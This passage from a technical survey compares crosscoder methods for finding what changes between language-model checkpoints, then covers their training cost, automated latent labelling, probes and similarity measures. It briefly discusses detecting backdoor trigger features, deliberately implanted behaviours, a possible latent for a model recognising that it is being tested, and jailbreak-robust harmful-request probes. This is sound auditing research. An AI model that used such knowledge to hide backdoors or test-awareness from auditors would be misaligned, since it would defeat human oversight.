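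The method also needs retuning when the models are less alike. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models trained separately on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models were almost at right angles.

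Designating some latents as shared helped, but a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and the team had to raise it to about 0.7. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect the lower ratio worked for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues because the earlier study compared a model with its fine-tuned version. The final crosscoder from Chaudhari and colleagues, which also used BatchTopK, explained about 87% of the variance and had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

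Those counts use a loose definition of exclusive. By the formula Chaudhari and colleagues give, a latent is exclusive to one model if its norm in the other is below 60% of its norm in the first. Minder and colleagues required 20% or less. The firing rates also complicate the scarcity explanation. Latents exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often, although both kinds had to compete with shared latents. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't inspect what any of the latents represented, so their conclusion that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features is tentative.

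Distant pretraining checkpoints may be more like these two models than like a model and its fine-tuned version. In Pythia, decoder vectors from before step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal to later ones, so a latent forced to keep the same vector across that point would reconstruct at least one side badly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention the alternative of tying only the norms, which would let a shared feature rotate and seems better suited to a long training run.

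### Setting aside latents for each model

One can also reserve latents for the differences between models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken describe a dedicated feature crosscoder, whose dictionary is divided before training into latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents. A latent dedicated to model A has no encoder or decoder for model B, so its decoder norm for model B is exactly zero and model B's reconstruction error can't influence it during training.

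One test of dedicated latents used synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of the two models. A concept counted as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Dedicated latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. They usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly marked as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

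In all three designs, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in its own training than shared ones, although dedicated latents shortened the delay. If its training stops early, a crosscoder will therefore tend to miss differences more than shared concepts, and its overall reconstruction error may barely reflect this.

On real models, the benefit is less certain. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 latents and dedicating 5% to each model. The dedicated design explained the same 81.7% of the variance as an ordinary crosscoder and found more latents for political differences. Three runs with different seeds all found a Qwen latent related to the Chinese government's political positions. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism and separate Qwen latents for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in only two of the three runs. Crosscoders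 with smaller dedicated parts found fewer of these narrow latents. The method may therefore find prominent differences repeatably, but whether it finds finer ones may depend on the seed and the size of the dedicated parts.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) also compares the two designs, whose training errors were the same to three decimal places. Correct tool use rose by an average of 32.9 percentage points in one model and 8.9 in the other with ordinary crosscoders, and by 30.5 and 6.1 points with dedicated latents. The second model gained less with dedicated latents, as it would if they separated the models better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

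Dedicated latents are also awkward for a series of checkpoints. If each group of latents covered one unbroken stretch of training, 32 checkpoints would need 528 groups. A simpler design would have one group for each starting checkpoint, whose latents could act from that checkpoint onward, but features that fade would have no suitable group. A pair of checkpoints needs only three groups, but Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that the method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, and two checkpoints of one run are related in much the same way.

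### Does forced exclusivity create false new features?

Forcing latents to be exclusive can create false new features, and probably did in the comparison of Llama and Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude pick out dedicated latents that might matter for safety, and it chose 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Latents for violence, hacking and sexual content made up 63% of the Qwen list and 77% of the Llama list, and many described much the same thing in both models. When given prompts on such topics, both models refused in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but acknowledge that many of these latents could be false positives.

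Jiralerspong and Bricken's separate test of exclusivity doesn't show whether a concept is exclusive to one model. They used a linear map to translate a latent's vector from one model to the other, steered both models with it, and had Claude rate how differently the two behaved. A random sample of latents with the highest exclusivity score included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap-year calculations in Qwen. Either model is very unlikely to lack a feature for such an ordinary topic. More likely, the translation failed, or the models represent the topic differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar distinction and claim only that the representation is exclusive, not the concept.

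With dedicated latents, the number of exclusive latents is also a poor measure of how much the models differ. The researcher sets the number in advance, and most of them become active during training whether or not the models differ much. At the end of training, 90.5% were alive in Qwen's part and 79.0% in Llama's. A crosscoder with dedicated latents for Pythia's steps 142,000 and 143,000 would probably also have thousands of them alive, although the model hardly changes between those steps. The relative decoder norm can't show that a supposedly new feature is shared, because it is 0 or 1 by design. Researchers would have to return to the activations, as Latent Scaling does, to check whether each such feature was already present in the other checkpoint.

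### Training on the difference itself

*Delta-Crosscoder* reserves capacity for differences between the models without forcing any latent to be exclusive to one model. Aly Kassem and colleagues designed it for narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one specific behaviour and its activations barely change. The few latents that would describe the change reduce the total error so little that BatchTopK seldom selects them.

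The method designates 20% of the latents as shared and gives them a larger allowance of active latents per token. It also adds a term to the loss that depends only on the other 80%:

```
Δ   = b − a
L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) f′‖²
```

Here a and b are the base and fine-tuned models' activations, W_base and W_ft are their decoders, and f′ is the list of latent strengths with every shared latent set to zero. The shared latents can therefore help rebuild each activation but can't account for the difference between them. About a tenth of the training text is prompts with answers written by one of the two models, which both models process. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain whatever it has learned.

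Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models deliberately given an unusual behaviour, such as bad financial advice or a false belief about baking. For each model, they checked whether at least one of the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms both affected the behaviour and fired on relevant text. The new method succeeded for all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded for six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with about 200 active latents per token succeeded for four or five, since the paper lists five successes but later gives the total as four.

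They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the behavioural tests. This shows that reserving latents for differences need not produce false ones. But the test is easy, because Δ is exactly zero for every token. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints would be a harder test, because another thousand steps of training change almost every activation slightly.

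The relative decoder norms in the real comparisons are surprisingly low. Kassem and colleagues report that the most extreme latent in a version trained without the fine-tuning data had a value of 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525, which they call comparable to the main results. At 0.525, the latent would count as shared under the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 that Lindsey and colleagues used. A behaviour can evidently change a great deal while the norm of the relevant latent hardly changes, so a search only for large differences in norm would miss it. Steering the base model with these latents often produced the trained behaviour too, which suggests that fine-tuning had sometimes made an existing feature more active instead of creating a new one.

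It is unclear how well the method would work in pretraining. Around Pythia's step 1,000, so many features change direction that Δ would contain most of the activation, and the extra loss would use latents on old features that had only rotated. An SAE trained only on Δ, the design that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares with a crosscoder, has the same problem. A feature of length 1 that rotates by 90 degrees leaves a difference of length 1.41, more than a completely new feature of length 1 would. Early checkpoints' answers are also too poorly written to be useful. Both methods seem more promising for comparing two late checkpoints, between which directions change slowly.

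### What a better loss can't recover

All these repairs work only if the text used to train the crosscoder activates the new feature. Bayazit and colleagues trained each Pythia crosscoder on 400 million tokens, about 0.13% of the amount used to train the model. If a kind of document occurred 1,000 times in the pretraining data, a random sample of that size would contain 1.3 examples on average and would have roughly a one-in-four chance of containing none. A feature that responds only to a secret trigger phrase would be even harder to find, unless the researcher already knew the phrase.

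The dictionary can also miss a new feature that always occurs with an old one in the sampled activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably distinguish two features that always occur together. Suppose the old feature contributes a vector of length 1, and the new one adds another of length 1 at right angles. A single latent could represent both. Across the checkpoints, its decoder norm would rise from 1 to 1.41 and its cosine with the early vector would fall to 0.71, so it would look like an old feature that had grown and rotated.

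Rare features are hard to learn even when the sample contains them, because a latent that seldom fires reduces the total error very little. The auxiliary loss that revives dead latents can make this worse. Jiralerspong and Bricken apply it to any latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 50 million tokens would count as dead most of the time, so training might make it represent a different feature.

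Some new features may be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector in SAEs and more than 90% of its length. The part that this function couldn't predict appeared to contain fewer unlearned features, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. A larger dictionary would therefore probably recover some of the missing content, but not all.

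Researchers can check which kinds of text have unusually large reconstruction error. If a crosscoder's error on legal text is about the same at every checkpoint except the last, where it is higher, the model may have learned something about legal text that no latent represents. Researchers couldn't tell from the error what the model learned, but they would know to add more legal text before training another dictionary.

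Most pretraining crosscoders read one middle layer, so they can also miss a feature that exists only near the model's output. A crosscoder can span several layers, like those in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), but covering all 12 layers of Pythia-160M at 32 checkpoints would mean reconstructing 384 activations for every token. By the earlier arithmetic, a feature present in one layer at the last two checkpoints would have a benefit of 2, compared with 384 for a feature present in every layer at every checkpoint. Training a separate crosscoder for each layer would be safer for finding features that appear late in training.

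Some features need more than one dimension. A model may arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes at least two. A dictionary of single directions represents such a shape with several latents, each covering a small part. If the circle formed gradually during training, the crosscoder might show only small changes in many separate latents, none of them labeled as part of a circle.

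Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, studied dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions. On synthetic data with 64 straight and 64 curved features, the best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variation on average, compared with 36% for ordinary SAE latents. Some features still split between two blocks.

Jerpelea and Ananthram's block crosscoder can miss differences in a new way. An ordinary latent has a single activation shared by both models, so it can't easily represent two unrelated features. A block has several activations, and each model's decoder can use different ones. In a synthetic test, the crosscoder often put two features in the same block when each was exclusive to a different model. Between two checkpoints, such a block would have substantial decoder norms at both and look shared, although one feature had disappeared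 and an unrelated one had formed. Dedicating blocks to each model made these collisions much rarer on the synthetic data. Jerpelea and Ananthram then applied the method to two image models, but not to language models or to checkpoints of a single run.

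## The cost of training and labelling

Training more crosscoders on neighbouring checkpoints, on more layers and with more random seeds would remedy many of the errors described above. The extra computation is practical for small open models. Interpreting the latents is harder, because each new crosscoder adds thousands of unlabelled ones.

### Reported training times

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and comparing three takes about 12. They trained crosscoders on nine pairs and three triplets, using three seeds for each, for a total of about 270 GPU hours. At the same rate, covering all 153 pairs of consecutive Pythia-1B checkpoints with one seed would take 918 hours, or a little over five weeks on a single GPU.

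Ge and colleagues report that memory and computation grow linearly with the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. A triplet should therefore take 9 hours rather than 12, but the reported times are only coarse estimates.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that training a crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute as training separate SAEs with F latents each, one for every source it covers. Sharing a dictionary does reduce the labelling work afterwards. Thirty-two SAEs with 32,768 latents each would leave about a million latents to name and match, while a crosscoder of the same width leaves 32,768.

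### An estimate for Pythia-6.9B

Ge and colleagues don't report GPU hours, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for a rough calculation. For Pythia-6.9B, the calculation uses 32 checkpoints, 32,768 latents, 4,096 dimensions and 800 million tokens of activations from layer 16 of 32.

The estimate counts additions and multiplications. Running a network on one token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training takes about 6, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Only the first 16 layers have to run to produce the activations. Each layer has about 12 × 4,096² weights, or 201 million, so the 16 layers have 3.2 billion.

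```
crosscoder weights    = 32 × 2 × 32,768 × 4,096          = 8.6 billion
stored activations    = 800 million × 32 × 4,096 × 2 B   = 210 TB
collecting them       = 2 × 3.2 billion × 800 million × 32 = 1.6 × 10²⁰
training crosscoder   = 6 × 8.6 billion × 800 million    = 0.4 × 10²⁰
training Pythia-6.9B  = 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 billion    = 124 × 10²⁰
```

The crosscoder has more weights than the model it describes. Storing each weight, its gradient and the optimiser's two running averages at four bytes each would take 137 GB, too much for one 80 GB GPU. Ge and colleagues therefore divide the checkpoints among several processes. Each process encodes and decodes its own checkpoints and exchanges only the sums that determine how strongly each latent activates. With eight GPUs, each would hold four checkpoints and about 17 GB of weights, gradients and running averages.

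Collecting the activations and training the crosscoder together take about 1.7% of the computation used to train the model. Running the checkpoints accounts for four-fifths of that. The storage figure assumes two bytes per number and a full copy of the activations on disk. Researchers could instead compute activations as needed and discard them, but they would then have to recompute them for every further crosscoder.

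The same assumptions give the cost of a crosscoder for each of the 153 consecutive pairs:

| | One crosscoder, 32 checkpoints | 153 pairs, activations reused | 153 pairs, activations recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per crosscoder | 8.6 billion | 0.54 billion | 0.54 billion |
| Collecting activations (10²⁰ operations) | 1.6 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Training (10²⁰ operations) | 0.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Share of the model's training computation | 1.7% | 9.6% | 16% |
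| Activations stored at once | 210 TB | 13 TB | None |

Reusing activations takes little storage if researchers work through the checkpoints in order, because after each pair they can keep the later checkpoint's activations for the next pair and delete the earlier one's. Each pairwise crosscoder fits on one GPU.

Operations can be roughly converted into time using the 6-hour figure from Bayazit and colleagues. By the same method, their pairwise comparison of Pythia-1B takes about 10¹⁸ operations, so their GPU averaged 45 trillion a second, about a seventh of the A100's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the 32-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B would take about 1,300 GPU hours and the 153 pairs about 7,400. This assumes that the 6 hours include collecting activations. Better-optimised code could be several times faster.

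These figures cover one layer and one seed. Training three seeds would raise the joint crosscoder's figure only from 1.7% to 2.3%, because all three can use the same activations, so it is hard to justify not checking results across seeds. Training a separate joint crosscoder for each of the 32 layers would bring the figure to about 13%.

The percentages would be much smaller for a model trained on more text. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 20 times as many tokens as Pythia-6.9B, so training a crosscoder of the same size would take less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the model. But a model trained for longer may also have more features and need a larger dictionary.

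### Where researchers can save

The simplest way to lower the estimate is to use fewer checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found nearly identical overall trends with 16 checkpoints instead of 32, which halves every figure in the estimate but also halves the time resolution. Choosing a few checkpoints by accuracy and activation similarity, as Bayazit and colleagues did, lowers the estimate further, but a change that affects neither measure could happen between the chosen checkpoints.

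Sparse kernels are programs that skip the multiplications for inactive latents, which greatly reduces the decoder's computation. Lindsey and colleagues expect them to help most in designs that spend more computation on decoders than on encoders. In the Pythia-6.9B estimate, though, the decoders account for only about a tenth of the total, and avoiding repeated runs of the checkpoints would save more computation.

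Limiting each latent to a few neighbouring sources is less promising. Lindsey and colleagues tried this across layers and found that it performed about as well as a smaller, unrestricted crosscoder with the same computing budget.

Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulty making many comparisons on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They suggest processing each checkpoint separately and combining the latent strengths step by step. Ge and colleagues suggest redesigning the crosscoder to take in checkpoints as training proceeds. Neither group tested its suggestion.

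### How many latents are there to review?

Nobody seems to have published a count of exclusive latents for every pair of neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. The chat-only counts for Gemma 2 2B give a rough range, from 134 with BatchTopK to about 3,000 with L1.

| Exclusive latents per pair | Total for 153 pairs | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | 20,502 | 1,700 hours |
| 3,000 | 459,000 | 38,000 hours |

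The larger total is about 19 years of full-time work for one person. The latents counted would include many false exclusives, as well as repeats of features that grow over several checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints late in training should also differ less than a base model and its chat version. But a reviewer would have to identify the repeats before discarding them.

A joint crosscoder has at most 32,768 latents to review, which would take about 2,700 hours, and each latent needs only one label for the whole run. This is a strong practical argument for the joint design, even though it tends to miss late features.

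### Automated labels and what they cost

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the now-standard pipeline for applying the labelling procedure described earlier to millions of latents. The pipeline collects activations on 10 million tokens and shows a language model 40 short passages for each latent.

Labels based only on the strongest activations may not fit weaker ones, but sampling evenly across all strengths can produce a label too broad to be useful. Rare latents may not fire on enough passages to support a label. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on a 10-million-token sample.

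Labelling latents can be very cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million latents. EleutherAI gives a higher estimate of $1,300 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Scoring the labels costs more than producing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 latents cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost $45.

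Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents*, tried a more thorough method. Their agent, a language model with access to tools, forms a hypothesis about a latent, writes sentences to test it, and can change the latent's strength to see how the output changes. This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. Applied to 459,000 latents, the various prices give very different bills:

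| Method | Cost for 459,000 latents |
|---|---|
| Labels only, Paulo and colleagues | $92 |
| Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EleutherAI | $400 or $2,600 |
| Labels and scores, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | $42,500 |
| Agent, Parkhamchuk and Payne | $179,000 to $780,000 |

Language model prices change quickly, so the ratios between costs are more useful than the amounts. Generating a label costs almost nothing, and most of the money goes to checking whether it is good.

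### How researchers score a label

A useful label should let a reader predict where the latent fires. The main tests give a language model the label and ask it to make that prediction:

- In simulation, it predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- In detection, it decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

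A label that identifies the right words but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. They also introduced intervention scoring, which measures whether changing a latent's strength makes the model write text that fits the label. This method suits latents that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by what activates them. For example, one latent makes Gemma write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

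High fuzzing scores can be misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. Neuronpedia's software had cut the positive examples so that the strongest activation was usually on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

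The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks on the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule's score would fall to 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, but each had only 16 examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, too few to be sure. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score that a rule can reach without the label. Another good control is to give the scorer a label from a different latent. On text without the position cue, one scorer's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels, so the scorer was evidently using them.

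### How often the labels are wrong

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 automated labels for a Gemma 2 2B SAE by hand, and 19 of them (38%) failed at least one of their criteria. Only two were factually wrong. Seven didn't match the range of text that activated the latent, seven described the input when the latent's effect on the output explained it better, and three were unclear or too long. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 26% to 52%.

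Interpretability researchers also labelled 27 latents using the full set of tools. Their labels scored 67.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for the standard automated labels and 81.6% for the agent's. One researcher wrote that a latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while the automated label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5%.

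Parkhamchuk and Payne believe the careful labels were better and that the scorer handled their qualifications poorly. They also suspect that many latents cannot be described cleanly in one sentence, since weaker activations look much noisier than the strongest ones. Selecting labels by score can therefore favour simple descriptions over complete ones.

Researchers who want only the latents relevant to one subject can ask a language model to pick them out, but the accuracy varies widely. For *Less is Enough* (2026), two annotators checked 100 latents per task that GPT-4o-mini had marked as relevant, and confirmed 84% to 86% of them. They didn't check rejected latents, so the audit didn't measure how many relevant ones the model missed.

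*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives that missing figure for a different task. A language model and three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate latents. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. If the psychologists were right, the model missed a quarter of the valid latents, and 64% of those it accepted were invalid. For a safety review, the missed quarter is the more serious problem, since extra latents only take time to check.

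### Labels in the pretraining studies

In Bayazit and colleagues' study, the annotators who labelled latents by hand also rated, from 0 to 1, how coherent each latent's examples were and how complex the pattern was. For BLOOM, they listed the languages involved. Native speakers checked labels in languages that none of the team spoke natively. The annotators could note which words a latent promotes, so their labels cover some output effects that standard automated labels miss.

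Besides the subjectivity of the labels, Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret. Some latents defeated them at every stage, however. In the three pairwise comparisons of Pythia-1B, they left 16 of 53 latents unlabelled:

| Checkpoints | Latents listed | No label |
|---|---|---|
| 128M and 1B | 18 | 5 |
| 1B and 4B | 18 | 3 |
| 4B and 286B | 17 | 8 |

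Nearly half the latents in the last comparison have no label, so the account of what Pythia learns after 4 billion tokens is based only on the latents that people could interpret. If abstract features are harder to recognise from a few passages than word endings are, the labelled latents will make the model look simpler than it is. The paper doesn't report an agreement rate between independent annotators, which would show how far to trust the existing labels.

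Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of only about 0.1% of the latents in their largest dictionary, and they don't report comparing its ratings with a person's. Claude saw only the passages that activated each latent most strongly, so it probably gave too low a rating to any latent with simple strong activations and varied weak ones. Random errors in the ratings would weaken the correlation between complexity and when a latent peaks. If 70% of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences in complexity, the measured correlation of 0.309 would correspond to a true one of about 0.37. A systematic error, such as rating rare latents as more complex, could raise or lower the measured correlation.

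### Ranking latents by their effect on a task

Both teams avoided reading whole dictionaries by ranking latents by their effect on a chosen task. With integrated gradients, the compute needed for ranking barely depends on dictionary size. Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero and took the top ten latents at each checkpoint, which reduced 16,384 latents to between 17 and 24 per Pythia comparison. Ge and colleagues needed only a few dozen of their 98,304 latents for verb agreement.

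If each of the 153 pairs produced 20 such latents, a reviewer would have 3,060 to read, which would take about 255 hours at five minutes each. A ranked list is also more informative than a list of exclusive latents, because every entry has an estimated effect on something the model does.

The drawback of ranking latents by their effect on a task is that someone has to choose the task first. A crosscoder can find a feature that nobody was looking for, but a list ranked by effect on verb agreement will leave it out unless it affects verb agreement. For example, if a model learned to recognise when it was being tested, the dictionary might contain a latent for this with a clear decoder norm and plenty of readable examples, but reviewers might never see it because no one had written a task that depended on it.

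Researchers could rank latents by their effect on the model's predictions over ordinary text, which requires no particular task. Ranking by average effect would favour common features such as punctuation, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens hardly changes the average, however important it is on that token. Ranking by the largest effect on any single token would give rare latents a better chance but would also add noise. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the remaining new latents to estimate how much the ranking had left out.

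## Comparison with probes and aggregate measures

A crosscoder is most useful when a model has changed and nobody knows what changed. A researcher who already knows what to look for may not need one, because a probe tests for a named property directly and with far less work. Someone who only wants to know when a model changed can use an aggregate measure, which needs neither labels nor a dictionary.

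### What a probe measures

The usual probe is a linear classifier:

```
p(x) = sigmoid(w · a(x) + b)
```

Here a(x) is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a bias, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. To build a probe for plural subjects, a researcher labels the subjects of some sentences as singular or plural, then adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. For Pythia-1B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, the probe has 2,049 parameters. A crosscoder with 16,384 latents for two checkpoints of the same model has about 134 million.

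The probe's accuracy on new examples shows whether a linear function can read the property from the activation, but not whether the model uses the property. The probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the label. For example, if most of the plural sentences came from news articles and most of the singular ones from recipes, a probe could score well by distinguishing news articles from recipes.

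At early checkpoints, a probe can also use the random network's fixed word vectors to memorise which words in its training set are plural. The remedy is to train the probe on some nouns, test it on others, and report its score at step 0 as a baseline.

### Frozen and retrained probes

To follow a property through training, researchers can either train a probe at one checkpoint, freeze w and b, and apply it to the other checkpoints, or train a new probe at each checkpoint on the same labelled sentences.

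A frozen probe can fail when the feature rotates. Suppose the probe's direction w has length 1, a plural noun adds a vector of length 2 in the direction of w, and a singular noun adds nothing. The probe classifies a noun as plural when its reading is above 1. If the feature rotates by 45 degrees, the reading for plural nouns falls from 2 to 1.41 and the probe still works. At 60 degrees the reading is 1, so the probe classifies every noun as singular, and at 90 degrees the reading is zero. A retrained probe would find the new direction and classify every noun correctly. The frozen probe can also give false positives if an unrelated feature rotates into the direction of w.

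In Pythia, most feature directions turn sharply near step 1,000. A probe frozen at the end of training would therefore probably fail at step 512, even if the feature was already there. Late in training, when directions change slowly, a frozen probe should last longer. Running both kinds is more informative than running either alone:

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
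| Works | Works | The feature remains and points in roughly the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The feature remains but has rotated |
| Fails | Fails | The feature is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

Researchers have used probes on checkpoints since at least 2021, when Liu and others probed the language model RoBERTa across its training (cited in Bayazit et al.). Ge and colleagues retrained their probes at every checkpoint when they tested whether decoder norms track the presence of a feature. He and colleagues used probes to show that Pythia could distinguish singular from plural subjects before it could choose the right verb.

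### Probes against sparse autoencoders

If a dictionary has found the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of its latents should do well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Most of its results are for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The paper compared them with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including the linear probe described above.

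Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose one method for each task, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the test score. Reporting the best test score from many SAE probes would have favoured SAEs, since some would do well by luck. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or by making one answer much rarer than the other. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in either case. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes also did no better than the linear probe in a direct comparison.

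On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, the linear probe usually did better than the SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" when the test text was in a different language from the training text. The SAE probe used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room latent improved the result a little, so the irrelevant latents explain part of the failure on that task.

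Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a more safety-relevant target. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on prompts with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

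They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. These probes did significantly worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The same test would be useful for crosscoders. If a probe for a property works on the final checkpoint's activations but not on the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the dictionary has missed at least part of that property.

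The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what such experiments show about SAEs, arguing that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

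Marks is right that classification isn't the main purpose of a dictionary. A linear probe can also combine many features, and harmful intent may not be a single feature in the model. But SAEs have also done poorly in tests that don't use probes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in synthetic data while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder, but the result weakens any argument that a crosscoder must have found the true features because it reconstructs activations well.

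None of these experiments used a crosscoder or compared checkpoints. But a crosscoder uses the same kind of dictionary and has to cover several models with it, so there is little reason to expect it to beat a probe on a named target.

A better argument for dictionaries is that they help with discovery, though simpler methods compete there too. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed the difference before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also had early success finding such flaws with SAEs, but found that simple methods could expose them too. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes promising SAE results that repeatedly lost their advantage once the researchers found a stronger baseline.

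### Similarity between activations

Aggregate measures need no named target. The simplest is the average cosine similarity between two checkpoints' activations for the same tokens. Other measures compare how the activations for different tokens relate to one another, so the two checkpoints needn't use the same directions. One of these is centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

```
mean cosine = average over x of a₁(x) · a₂(x) / (‖a₁(x)‖ × ‖a₂(x)‖)
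linear CKA  = ‖X₂ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₁ᵀX₁‖ × ‖X₂ᵀX₂‖)
```

Here a₁(x) and a₂(x) are the first and second checkpoints' activations for token x. X₁ is a table with one row per token, containing the first checkpoint's activations minus their average, and X₂ is the same for the second checkpoint. In the CKA formula, the vertical bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps the directions that explain most of the variance at each checkpoint. It then finds the pair of weighted combinations of these directions, one from each checkpoint, that correlates most strongly, repeats this for the remaining directions, and averages the correlations. Bayazit and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Saphra and Lopez that used SVCCA to follow language models through training.

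Three small cases, each with four tokens and two dimensions, show how differently these measures respond:

| Change between checkpoints | Activations before | Activations after | Mean cosine | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything rotates by 90 degrees | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One feature becomes three times as strong | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3), (0, −3) | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
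| A second feature appears | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, −0.5) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.97 |

In the first case, the model has lost no information, yet the cosine falls to its value for unrelated vectors. In the third, the model has gained a feature, but SVCCA doesn't change. It averages over the smaller number of directions, and the only direction at the first checkpoint still has a perfect match. A researcher who found a low cosine but a high CKA could reasonably suspect a rotation.

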